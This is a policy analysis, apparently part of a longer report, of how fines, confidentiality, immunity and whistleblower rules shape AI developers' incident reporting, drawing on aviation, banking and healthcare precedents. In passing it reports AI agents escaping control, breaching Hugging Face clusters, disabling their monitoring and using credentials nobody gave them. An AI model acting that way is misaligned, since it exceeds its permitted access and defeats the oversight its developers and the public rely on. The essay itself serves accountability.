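Inspectors can discover incidents that a firm hasn't reported, but the risk of discovery won't make a firm report unless being caught would cost more than reporting. The maximum fines in California and New York are so low that a frontier developer guided only by money would often stay silent. The EU's maximum is high enough to change that, but very large fines can also lead firms to report every doubtful case.

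### When reporting is cheaper than silence

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modelled people and firms that cause harm and can own up to it. A firm that reports pays a certain penalty, *r*. If it stays silent, the authority examines it with probability *p* and makes it pay a larger penalty, *s*. The firm therefore reports if:

r ≤ p × s

A firm that faced a 30% chance of examination and a $100 million penalty for silence would report as long as reporting cost it no more than $30 million.

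If a firm reports an incident, the authority can charge it exactly *p* × *s* without weakening deterrence, because the firm then expects to lose the same amount whether it reports or not. The authority also saves money, since it needn't examine firms that have reported. If 20 of 100 firms have had an incident and the authority examines 30% of those that haven't reported, it examines 30 firms when none report and 24 when all 20 do. Kaplow and Shavell note that the same reasoning applies to accidents, such as a chemical spill at a firm that took precautions, so it can apply to escaped AI agents too.

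In this model, the penalty is the only cost of reporting. A developer that reports an escape may also lose customers or face lawsuits, even if the authority fines it nothing. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, include these "disclosure costs". With them, a firm should report if:

cost of reporting < chance of discovery × (fine + damage on discovery)

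Suppose an incident would cost a developer $50 million in lost business and legal claims, whether it reports the incident or somebody else exposes it. The chance of discovery is 30%, and the fine for silence is $1 million. The expected cost of silence is then:

0.30 × ($1 million + $50 million) = $15.3 million

Silence is about $35 million cheaper than reporting. To reverse that, the fine would have to exceed about $117 million:

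$50 million / 0.30 − $50 million ≈ $117 million

If the fine were 3% of turnover, a firm with a turnover of $40 billion would face a fine of $1.2 billion. The expected cost of silence would then be $375 million, so the firm would report. But if the chance of discovery fell to 3%, that cost would be only $37.5 million, and silence would again be cheaper than reporting.

| Chance of discovery | Fine needed to make reporting cheaper |
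|---|---|
| 90% | $6 million |
| 50% | $50 million |
| 30% | $117 million |
| 10% | $450 million |
| 3% | $1.6 billion |
| 1% | $5 billion |

The chance of discovery varies between incidents at the same firm, and is probably lowest for those that stay inside the firm's network. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that some people don't report because they know detection is unlikely in their case. A moderate fine would therefore mostly prompt reports of incidents that the authority had a good chance of discovering anyway.

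The losses a firm suffers when its concealment is discovered can matter more than the fine. If the reaction of customers and courts cost the firm more than $166 million, it would report even if the fine were only $1 million. Managers don't always make this calculation. Some report because the law requires it, and others underestimate the chance of getting caught. The example is therefore more useful for identifying fines that are too small to matter than for predicting what a particular firm will do.

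### Fining firms for incidents they missed

Laube and Böhme's model has two firms with connected computer systems. Each decides how much to spend on security and whether to report the breaches it detects. The authority audits firms at random and fines any firm with an unreported breach. Firms report only if the chance of an audit is at least:

disclosure cost / (disclosure cost + fine)

This is the earlier rule applied to a firm whose disclosure cost is the same whether it reports or gets caught. With a disclosure cost of $50 million and a fine of $1 million, the authority would have to audit 98% of firms to deter silence. If it audits none, no fine is large enough to do so.

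When the fine equals the disclosure cost, the authority has to audit half of all firms. Laube and Böhme note that Germany had 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012, which would mean more than 40,000 audits. An AI authority would oversee so few developers that it could audit them all every year. But the audits in the model find every breach, whereas a real audit that samples runs at random can easily miss an incident, so a developer that expects an audit every year may still expect to get away with hiding a particular incident.

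Auditors also can't tell whether a firm hid a breach or never noticed it. Laube and Böhme assume in their illustrations that firms fail to detect 20% of breaches. A firm that reports every breach it knows about can still be fined for those it missed, so an authority that raises the fine to save on audits also punishes honest firms more.

Fining only the firms that knew about an incident would reward firms for not looking, though it might seem fairer. In the running example, a developer that notices an incident and reports it loses $50 million. If it never notices and can't be fined for ignorance, it faces only a 30% chance of losing $50 million, or $15 million on average. Good monitoring would therefore cost it an average of $35 million per incident, on top of the price of the monitoring itself.

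A law can reduce this problem by penalising poor monitoring directly. The EU can fine a provider that breaks the rules, whether on purpose or through negligence. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, so a developer that promised to monitor its agents and didn't could be liable even for incidents it knew nothing about. Fining developers for broken promises gives them a reason to promise less, unless the law itself specifies what they must monitor.

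Laube and Böhme doubt that reporting laws are worthwhile unless the authority is very good at learning from breaches and passing on the lessons. They are pessimistic partly because they count fines as a cost to society, although the state receives the money. Kaplow and Shavell treat fines as a transfer that costs society nothing. On the other hand, Laube and Böhme leave out the cost of the audits. Neither choice affects their rule for when a firm will report.

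### The maximum fines for AI developers

The California Business and Professions Code's *§ 22757.15* (2025) contains SB 53's penalties, and the New York State Senate's *§ 1427. Violations* (2026) contains the RAISE Act's. The European Commission's *Article 101* reproduces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The last column shows each maximum applied to the running example.

| Law | Maximum fine | Chance of discovery needed to make reporting cheaper |
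|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 98% |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 98%, then 94% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 4%, with a turnover of $40 billion |

Both state laws set fines only for large frontier developers, which in California means those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller firms that train a model above the computing threshold must also report incidents, but the laws' penalty sections don't apply to them.

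Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty in California, and New York's law also gives private parties no right to sue. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the accusation, and the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A group that believes a developer has hidden an incident can complain to the state but can't sue for the fine. A firm that hides an incident is therefore less likely to be fined than to be found out, because the Attorney General must learn of the incident, sue and win.

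Lawmakers in both states cut the fines before the laws took effect. California reduced its maximum from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* (2025) reports that New York lowered its fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The original amounts would have made little difference in the example, because even with a $30 million fine, the expected cost of silence would be $24 million.

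An earlier California bill would have tied penalties to the cost of the computing used, up to 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that used $1 billion of computing, the maximums would be $100 million and $300 million, compared with the $117 million in the example.

The state maximums also depend on what counts as one violation, which neither penalty section defines. If a developer fails to report ten incidents and each is a separate violation, the maximum is $10 million in California and $28 million in New York. If a court treats them all as one violation, the maximum is $1 million in either state, and a developer that has hidden one incident can hide the other nine without raising the maximum fine.

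If each day of silence counted as a separate violation, a developer that kept quiet for 117 days could owe California $117 million, enough to change its decision in the example. But neither section mentions days, so a court might well reject that reading. A legislature could resolve this by making each unreported incident a separate violation and adding a penalty for each week of delay.

The EU's text is clearer about delay, because the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of an infringement when it sets a fine. It must also keep the fine proportionate and take into account any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. A first fine could therefore be far below the maximum. For the firm in the example, a tenth of the maximum would be $120 million, which is still just enough to make it report.

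A firm may have to pay more than these amounts. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, for example, uses other laws and asks the court to make OpenAI give up profits, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### Late and misleading reports

SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to report an incident "as required", which presumably includes missing the 15-day deadline. But the maximum penalty is the same whether the report is a day late or never filed, leaving a court to distinguish the two by severity. Once a developer has missed the deadline, it may see little point in filing. A fine that starts low and rises every week would give it a reason to file without further delay, provided the fine for filing late always stays below the fine for being caught not filing.

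A legal cap can limit the penalty for years of incomplete reporting. In January 2015, the American road safety regulator announced that Honda would pay $70 million, half for failing to report 1,729 claims of death and injury over about eleven years and half for failing to report warranty and other claims. The law at the time capped the fine for a related series of violations at $35 million, so the fine for the missing death and injury claims came to about $20,000 each. Honda attributed the omissions largely to mistakes in entering and coding data, so the case may have had as much to do with poor record-keeping as with concealment.

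In October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi struck her, stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise reported the crash to the road safety regulator, but its early reports left out the dragging. In 2024, the company agreed to pay the regulator $1.5 million and, in a separate criminal case over a false report, a $500,000 fine.

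By then California had suspended the company's permits for driverless cars. For a company trying to build a robotaxi business, losing permission to operate was a much heavier penalty than $2 million. SB 53 doesn't require AI developers to hold a permit, so California has none to suspend.

A firm may be more tempted to file a misleading report than to stay silent, because the report meets the deadline and officials who think they already know what happened have less reason to investigate. Kaplow and Shavell cover this in a version of their model with several harmful acts, where a firm can admit to a lesser act than the one it committed. To deter this, the expected penalty for lying must be at least as large as what the firm saves by understating the harm. The authority therefore has to investigate some firms that have reported, as well as some that haven't.

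Suppose a full report would cost the developer $50 million, but one that leaves out the worst details would cost only $10 million. If the authority later discovers the omission, the developer loses the other $40 million and pays a fine. With a 30% chance of discovery, a fine above about $93 million makes the full report cheaper. But if the misleading report lowers that chance to 10%, the fine has to exceed $360 million. The authority could keep the chance of discovery higher by asking for the logs behind a sample of reports.

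The state laws also penalise some false statements, but California exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, according to the California State Assembly analysis. In the EU, the Commission can fine a provider up to the same 3% maximum for giving it "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". That would cover an omission like Cruise's if the firm made it when answering a formal request. A firm that gives national authorities false information about AI *systems* faces a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*.

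An authority should not treat every error as a false report, because a firm that fears a fine for each early mistake will write as little as possible. Fines make more sense for a firm that knew its report was wrong, or found out later and didn't correct it.

### When fines bring in too many reports

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) explains how a high fine can make reporting less useful. In its model, banks must tell the government about transactions that look like money laundering. A bank can't be sure whether a transaction is criminal, and a short report can't convey how suspicious it seemed. The government fines the bank for not reporting a transaction that proves to be laundering, but never for reporting an innocent customer. As the fine rises, the bank reports transactions that it finds less and less suspicious. Eventually it reports everything, and the government learns nothing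 from the reports.

The same could happen with AI. Suppose a developer's monitoring raises 10,000 alerts, of which 100 are reportable incidents, and staff who review an alert judge it correctly 90% of the time. They will flag 1,080 alerts, including 90 of the reportable incidents. If the developer reports only the flagged alerts, 8.3% of its reports will be reportable incidents. If it reports all 10,000 alerts, only 1% will be, and the authority will have to read 8,920 more reports to find 10 more incidents.

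The costs from the running example show which fine would make the firm do this. Let each report also cost $5,000 to prepare, and assume that the authority eventually recognises the real incidents among the reports. If *q* is the chance that an alert is real, the firm reports it when:

$5,000 + q × $50 million < q × 0.30 × (fine + $50 million)

For the suspicious alerts, *q* is 8.3%, and the firm reports them once the fine exceeds about $117 million. For the rest, *q* is about 0.1%, and the firm reports them once the fine exceeds about $132 million. A fine of $125 million would therefore work well, because the firm would report only the suspicious alerts, but this depends on the chance of discovery being 30%. The firm would report nothing if the chance were 25% and everything if it were 35%. No legislature could set a fine that precisely. California's maximum fine is far too low to make the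 firm report everything, while the EU's could easily do so.

Takáts finds American evidence that fits his model. Fines on banks rose over the decade before his paper, particularly after the Patriot Act of 2001. Three banks paid between $24 million and $50 million each for failing to report suspicious activity. Banks filed more reports, but prosecutions for money laundering fell while estimates of the amount laundered stayed stable. Regulators also complained of "defensive filing". This evidence is suggestive, but prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities.

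Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used confidential data from the Bank of Italy and the country's anti-money-laundering authority to examine how banks' reporting changed after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authority followed up by intervening, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. The study did not test the effect of higher maximum fines, but it supports raising the chance of discovery before raising fines. The arithmetic also supports this when fines are small or uncertain.

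Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report, so that banks have a reason not to file worthless ones. Kaplow and Shavell recommend the highest possible penalty for silence. They disagree because Takáts assumes banks that are honest but unsure what they have seen, while Kaplow and Shavell assume firms that know what they did. A developer can be in either position, depending on the incident.

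It would therefore make sense to set the highest fines for unmistakable events, such as an agent using a password that nobody gave it, and lower ones for honest misjudgements about whether a risk had materially increased. American banking law makes a similar distinction between types of report. Banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, which an inspector can easily check afterwards, and they use their judgement about other suspicious activity. Launderers split their deposits to stay below the limit, so the fixed rule isn't enough. This is another reason for an AI law to keep a general clause beside its list.

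A reporting fee seems less suitable for AI. It would discourage reports of near misses, which the authority wants. There are also few enough developers that an official could instead tell a firm to review its alerts properly before sending them.

### Whether managers should be personally liable

The penalties in California, New York and the EU apply to developers, not to the people who run them. A $1 million fine is small for a company with a turnover of $40 billion, and its managers don't have to pay it. A manager whose bonus depends on releasing a model on time might hide an incident even when reporting it would be better for the company. Personal liability would give that manager a reason to report.

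Kaplow and Shavell give a theoretical argument for punishing silence with prison. The threat of prison would let the authority examine fewer firms and still persuade firms to report. In their basic model nobody goes to prison, because everyone who has caused harm reports it. They cite an American law under which failing to report a release of hazardous substances can already lead to imprisonment.

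The argument weakens once the authority can make mistakes. Kaplow and Shavell point out that if all the guilty report, the only people the authority punishes for false reporting are innocent. Real regimes will never get that close to complete reporting, but the danger of punishing innocent people is serious where the law is as vague as SB 53's clause on deception. A manager could honestly decide that an episode didn't show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and a prosecutor could disagree after something worse happened.

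Personal liability should probably apply only to people who knowingly conceal a reportable incident or sign a statement they know to be false. Managers who fear prosecution for honest mistakes would have good reason to forward every alert. They might also prefer not to hear about incidents, and staff might hesitate to tell them. Requiring a signed nil return that describes the firm's search for incidents would help discourage managers from avoiding this knowledge, because a manager who ordered no search would have to admit that in writing or lie.

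## Protecting firms and employees who report

Besides fining those who fail to report, lawmakers can encourage reporting by shielding those who do from some of the consequences. Each protection in the table reduces a different consequence.

| Protection | Cost it lowers | Cost that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality toward the public | Bad publicity and lost customers | Fines and legal claims, and the publicity if the report leaks |
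| Exemption from freedom-of-information requests | The risk that a journalist or rival gets the report by asking the authority for it | The risk of leaks |
| *Use limitation*, a rule that restricts what an authority may do with a report | Penalties that rest on the report as evidence | Penalties that rest on other evidence |
| Reduced fines for prompt reports | Part of the fine for whatever the incident reveals | The rest of the fine, and private claims |
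| Immunity | The whole official penalty for the incident | Lost business, and claims that the immunity doesn't cover |

### What protection is worth to a firm

In the example used for fines, a developer facing California's maximum fine loses $15.3 million on average if it doesn't report an incident and $50 million if it reports one without protection.

A perfectly confidential report doesn't make the incident public, but there is still a 30% chance that somebody else exposes it, so the firm expects to lose 30% of $50 million, or $15 million. Reporting now costs the firm slightly less than staying silent, even though the fine is tiny.

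But the difference is only $300,000, and it disappears if the firm doubts the promise of secrecy. A leak does extra damage only in the 70% of cases that would otherwise have stayed hidden:

extra cost = 0.70 × chance of a leak × $50 million

If the chance of a leak is above about 0.9%, not reporting is again cheaper for the firm than reporting. With a $10 million fine, reporting would remain cheaper up to a leak risk of nearly 9%. A state with low fines must therefore keep reports almost perfectly secret, which it can't do if anyone can request them.

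California keeps incident reports largely confidential. Developers and members of the public can file them confidentially, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and SB 53 exempts them from the state's public-records law. Cal OES publishes only anonymised, aggregated information in its annual report, according to Mondaq, but there are so few developers that readers may still guess which firm an entry describes. SB 53 also appears not to limit how the state can use a report, so a firm's lawyers have to assume that the Attorney General could use it against the firm.

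Reducing fines for developers that report matters little in California, where fines are already small, but it could matter in the EU. Suppose an incident reveals failings for which the Commission would fine a developer $200 million, or $1.2 billion if the developer hid the incident. Suppose also that the developer faces another $50 million in costs whenever the incident becomes known. If the chance of discovery is 10%, staying silent costs the developer $125 million on average, and reporting costs $250 million. The developer will report only if the Commission cuts the fine for prompt reporters to below $75 million.

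The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, goes further. According to its *AC 120-66C* (2020), it forgoes enforcement against organisations that detect their own violations, disclose them and promptly fix the cause. Reducing fines rather than waiving them would preserve more of the incentive to avoid incidents.

### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines' pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

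The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and ran it for about a year "without result", according to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980). Pilots' and other aviation groups distrusted the regulator, partly because they believed it had manipulated or left out data in an earlier study of near collisions. In April 1976, NASA took over as a *trusted intermediary*, a body with no enforcement powers that receives reports and passes on the lessons without naming the reporter.

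FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes two protections for pilots and other aviation workers who file reports. The FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone. NASA returns the strip of the form that identifies the reporter and keeps no copy of it.

The second is a limited immunity for cases that the FAA hears about from somebody else, such as an air traffic controller. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if:

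- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate
- it involved no crime or accident, and didn't show that the pilot lacked competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip serves as that proof.

NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with names attached, so its reporting scheme protects people who report near misses but not accidents. Most incidents that must be reported under SB 53 involve death, injury or catastrophe, and so resemble the accidents that NASA's scheme excludes. NASA's protections would suit AI near misses, such as an agent that escapes and harms nobody.

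NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The failure of the FAA's programme suggests that pilots care a great deal about who receives their reports. But the FAA had also won the support of pilots' organisations by the time NASA took over, so the change of recipient may not be the only reason NASA's programme succeeded.

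The immunity was originally much broader, and one timely report protected everyone involved in an incident. In 1979, the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish this "blanket immunity" because he thought it stopped the agency from enforcing its rules. After protests he accepted a compromise, and today each person has to file their own report to be protected. Reporting has grown enormously since then, so it evidently didn't depend on immunity that broad.

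The growth doesn't show that reporting has become more complete. Pilots can now file online, and airlines send in copies of reports from their own schemes. The number of reports also depends on the amount of air traffic. It fell by 39% in 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic.

Immunity also affects which incidents people report. Pilots often file to obtain the waiver, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *NASA ASRS reports*. NASA probably receives more reports of events in which a pilot fears having broken a rule than of equally dangerous events in which nobody broke one. NASA's *ASRS*, which argues for confidential reporting, acknowledges that voluntary reports are not a representative sample.

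The quality of the reports is harder to judge because NASA does not verify them, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. NASA's analysts can phone a reporter before they remove the name, which they could not do if reports were anonymous. In 1979 they needed to call about 16% of reporters and reached 70% of those. The reports have been useful even though they are unverified and incomplete. By April 2026, NASA had used them to issue more than 8,150 safety alerts.

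### The EU's "just culture" rules

*Just culture* is the principle that staff should not be punished for honest mistakes but should still be held responsible for wilful or extreme ones. The EU wrote it into aviation law in Article 16 of Regulation 376/2014, which covers both mandatory and voluntary reports. The United Kingdom has kept a version of the article, titled *Protection of the information source*, which replaces European authorities with British ones.

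Under the British version, the aviation authority does not start proceedings over an inadvertent breach it knows about only because somebody reported it. If disciplinary or administrative proceedings begin for another reason, nobody may use the report against the person who filed it or anyone it mentions. Employers may not penalise those people because of the report. Each organisation must consult its staff and write internal rules that guarantee this protection, and an employee can complain to the authority if the employer breaks them.

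These protections don't cover wilful misconduct, or a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. The EU's earlier rule, *Protection of the source of information* (2008), excluded "gross negligence". The longer wording gives employees a better idea of how bad a mistake has to be before protection ends. Neither version changes criminal law, so a prosecutor may still bring charges.

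It is unclear how much these rules have changed the number or quality of reports. For AI, the ban on employers penalizing staff who report may be the most useful part. An engineer who left a hole in a test environment has a reason to patch it quietly, and a promise from Cal OES to the company doesn't protect the engineer. Protection from the employer would encourage staff to report incidents within the firm.

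### Denmark's duty to report without sanctions

Denmark's patient-safety law, which took effect in January 2004, is closer to an AI reporting law because it makes reporting compulsory. *The Danish patient safety experience* (Lundgaard, Raboel and colleagues, 2005) describes how it works. Hospital staff must report adverse events and near misses, the regions that own the hospitals must act on them, and the National Board of Health must spread the lessons. The regions remove the names of patients and staff before sending reports to the Board.

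According to Graversen (2019), the employer, the supervisory authority and the criminal courts may not sanction a health worker because of a report. If the patient complains, the disciplinary system can still investigate and punish the worker for the event itself, but it has no access to the report.

Danish hospital staff filed 5,740 reports in the first year, almost twice the 3,000 or so that the Board had expected. Most gave their names although they could have stayed anonymous, which Lundgaard and colleagues take as a sign of trust. Having names also let hospitals ask follow-up questions. But Denmark introduced the national system, the duty and the protection together, so we can't tell from the figures which of the three led people to report.

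Nor do they show that reporting was anywhere near complete. A Danish study of 1,097 patient records had found adverse events in 9% of admissions, and judged 40% of those events preventable. At that rate, about 160,000 admissions would produce 5,740 preventable events:

5,740 / (0.09 × 0.40) ≈ 159,000

Danish hospitals admit several times that many patients a year. The comparison is rough because the duty did not yet cover every type of event and the reports included near misses. Even so, a scheme can receive twice as many reports as expected and still miss most incidents.

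Denmark extended the scheme to primary care in 2010 and to patients and relatives in 2011, which should bring in events that staff overlook. Reports then fell by 16%, from 51,039 in 2013 to 42,797 in 2016. Officials could not tell whether there had been fewer incidents, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Patient safety incidents in Danish hospitals seriously under-reported* (2017). Even after more than a decade of protected reporting, they would have needed a separate measure of how complete the reports were to know.

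The reports were useful in some cases. Copenhagen's hospitals received 12 reports of surgery on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body, including five errors caught before the first incision, and adopted a checking procedure in response. But *Patient safety in a health technology assessment perspective* (Jensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2010) found no evidence that the law had improved patient safety overall, despite the substantial resources spent on it.

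### Whether protection shields negligence

Immunity can protect negligent developers. For example, a developer might ignore months of warnings before its agent wrecks a small company's database. If a confidential report gave the developer immunity, the state could not punish it, and the company might never learn whose agent was responsible.

Supporters of protection reply that a law can protect the report and still allow investigation of the underlying facts. The FAA can investigate what a controller saw, and a Danish patient can complain about an injury. In both cases, somebody other than the reporter has evidence. But if an AI incident happens inside a developer's own network, the developer may have all the evidence.

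California's lawsuit cites OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control, which the company gave the state's investigators. A rule covering only reports to Cal OES would not have protected that figure. A broader rule would have, but the state would then have had to count the incidents from OpenAI's records, which the state says OpenAI has largely not handed over. The underlying facts stay available to the state only if the law also requires developers to keep their logs and hand them over.

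A second lawsuit relies on what OpenAI published. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in September 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports. Much of LASST's account comes from OpenAI's technical report and METR's independent one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). For example, LASST quotes OpenAI's statement that the agents gained administrative access to several of Hugging Face's computer clusters in under 13 hours.

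Other developers could conclude that they should publish less. Publishing has done OpenAI little harm so far, since LASST wants court orders and legal fees but no damages, and OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". Hugging Face also recovered its own record of the attack, so OpenAI could not have hidden everything by staying silent. A rule limiting how reports to an authority can be used would not have helped OpenAI here, because anyone can quote a public document.

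Lawmakers also have to decide whether to protect evidence that investigators find because of a report. The FAA's ban covers information derived from reports, and the agency can easily comply because NASA never tells it who reported what. An AI authority would find such a ban harder to follow if it received reports with the developer's name on them. A ban on derived evidence would also let a negligent developer file a report to make its own logs unusable. It would be safer to bar the report itself as evidence against the firm but let investigators request the logs. This gives firms less protection, because investigators can still use the report to decide where to look.

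Victims should hear about an incident even when the public doesn't, but this raises the cost of reporting again. Suppose $20 million of the $50 million in the example consists of victims' claims. If the developer has to notify the victims when it reports, it faces those claims for certain and a 30% chance of losing the other $30 million:

$20 million + 0.30 × $30 million = $29 million

The fine for not reporting would then have to exceed about $47 million to make reporting cheaper. That is far above California's maximum fine but well below the $117 million needed when reports have no protection.

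### Employees as a second source

Employees can tell an authority about incidents that their firm has decided not to report. Their reports are most valuable for incidents inside the developer's network. If outsiders have only a 3% chance of exposing such an incident, the fine needed to make an unprotected report cheaper than silence is about $1.6 billion. If five employees also know about the incident and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance of discovery rises to 43% and the fine needed falls to about $67 million. The fine would fall less if all five feared the same manager, because their decisions would no longer be independent.

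According to Mondaq, SB 53's whistleblower rules cover only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop these employees from disclosing, or punish them for disclosing, that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or that it has violated the law. An employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for an order to stop it, in addition to any remedies under other laws. Large developers must also let covered employees report such concerns anonymously inside the company.

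An engineer who works on training software and sees an agent disable its monitoring may not be covered by the whistleblower rules. The engineer can still use Cal OES's public portal, but would have to rely on other laws for protection against the employer. The rules also protect only some disclosures, which leaves some of the same gaps as the reporting duty. If a firm illegally hides a reportable incident, a safety employee can disclose that as a violation. But if an agent breaks into a server and harms nobody, the firm may have no duty to report it, and the employee would have to show a danger of catastrophe to be protected.

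The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool is open to anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, including engineers, contractors and compliance staff, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*. They can write in any EU language through a secure inbox, where they can follow the case and answer questions without giving their names. The AI Office's general complaint tool and its channel for companies that build on others' models both require identification. Even with an anonymous report, the employer may guess who sent it if only a few people knew about the incident.

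There is little direct evidence that insiders reveal what AI firms withhold. Wei and Heim's review leaves out whistleblowing but cites an emergency-room study in which health workers' reports identified the most new incidents, while patients, families and the hospital's risk managers added others. The study supports collecting reports from several sources, but those sources were not necessarily revealing anything that had been concealed.

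Aviation offers somewhat better evidence. Before the TWA crash, the warning from the near miss by the other airline's pilots never left that company, although the airline did not conceal the incident. NASA's scheme now lets pilots, cabin crew and mechanics send such warnings outside their companies themselves. The FAA also runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. NASA suggests that companies may be tempted to suppress safety information that makes them look bad, but the volume of reports doesn't show how often they suppress it.

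An AI authority could start to find out how complete a firm's reports are by checking how many of the incidents employees report were already in the firm's filings. This would probably make the firm's reporting look less complete than it is, because employees have little reason to report an incident they know the firm has reported.

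## Collecting reports from firms that compete

OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic, a competitor, to search its own records and helped it find its own failures. OpenAI got the bad publicity and, later, the lawsuits.

Any firm has reasons to hide its failures, and competition gives it more. Customers who leave go to a rival, and the rival learns from the failure without suffering it. A detailed report may also give away trade secrets, such as what an unreleased model can do.

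### Why two rivals both stay silent

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each had an incident that the other could learn from. As in the earlier example, reporting costs a firm $50 million. Staying silent costs it $15 million on average, because there is a 30% chance that somebody else exposes the incident. Suppose also that each firm would save $60 million by learning from the other's report.

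The table shows what each firm gains or loses, in millions of dollars. Under the reporting duty, a firm that doesn't report an incident risks a $150 million fine, which costs it another $45 million on average.

| What the firms do | No duty | Duty enforced on both | Duty enforced only on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report | A +10, B +10 | A +10, B +10 | A +10, B +10 |
| A reports, B stays silent | A −50, B +45 | A −50, B 0 | A −50, B +45 |
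| A stays silent, B reports | A +45, B −50 | A 0, B −50 | A 0, B −50 |
| Both stay silent | A −15, B −15 | A −60, B −60 | A −60, B −15 |

Without a duty to report, A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by staying silent whatever B does. If B reports, A gains $45 million by staying silent and $10 million by reporting. If B stays silent, A loses $15 million by staying silent and $50 million by reporting. B faces the same choice, so both stay silent and lose $15 million each, although each would gain $10 million if both reported.

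If the state enforces the duty on both firms, each does better by reporting, regardless of what the other does. If it enforces the duty only on A, then A reports and loses $50 million, while B stays silent and gains $45 million.

Firms gain from the duty only if the authority shares the lessons from their reports, and if those lessons are worth more to each firm than the $35 million that reporting adds to its costs. If the authority doesn't share them, each firm loses $50 million, compared with $15 million without the duty. The public might still benefit, but developers would have a strong reason to lobby against the law.

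A handful of developers that deal with each other for years could in principle agree to share incident reports, and to stop sharing them with any firm that hides incidents. But a firm that hears nothing from a rival can't tell whether the rival hid incidents or had none.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, found a similar problem even without any loss of reputation. In their model, two firms each decide how much to spend on security, and each can pass on some of what its spending teaches it. Suppose each would spend $10 million if it worked alone, and sharing gives each firm half the benefit of the other's spending. In the simplest version of the model, each then spends:

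($10 million − 0.5 × $10 million) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ $6.7 million

Both firms are as secure as before and spend a third less. But if A stops sharing while B continues, B has to spend the full $10 million again. That extra spending gives A more to learn from B, so A needs to spend only $5 million. Each firm therefore saves money by withholding what it knows. Gordon and colleagues conclude that enforced sharing lowers both firms' costs, but that firms free to choose will share nothing.

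*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) cites a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident. Fewer than 10% notified an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), an industry body for sharing security information. The paper explains that the American government encouraged companies to set up ISACs. Some respondents may not have belonged to an ISAC, so the survey doesn't show how often members withheld information.

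Gordon and colleagues' model probably understates the problem for AI. They assume that a firm gains nothing when its rival suffers a breach, and they note that any such gain would be a further reason not to share. They also show that enforced sharing can make firms less secure. In one example, a firm that receives a rival's information cuts its own security spending so far that its chance of a breach rises by about 4%. The firm still benefits because its savings exceed the increase in its expected losses. With AI, much of the loss may fall on outsiders, so an authority should check that developers don't cut their own testing once they can read each other's reports.

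### Rankings that punish the firm that looks hardest

A public ranking of developers by number of reported incidents would make the incentives worse. Suppose two developers each have 20 incidents in a year. One monitors its agents closely, finds 80% of the incidents and reports 16, while the other finds 20% and reports 4. The careful firm would look four times as dangerous, and the easiest way to improve its rank would be to monitor less.

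The safer firm can even rank last. A careful firm that had 10 incidents and reported 8 would rank below a rival that had 20 and reported 4.

An authority that knew each firm's detection rate could correct the counts by dividing each firm's reports by its rate, since 16 / 0.8 and 4 / 0.2 both equal 20. An auditor could estimate the rate by planting staged escapes in a firm's logs and counting how many the firm finds. The estimate would be least reliable for the firm that detects the least. If the careless firm's detection rate could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, its 4 reports could mean anywhere from about 13 to 40 incidents.

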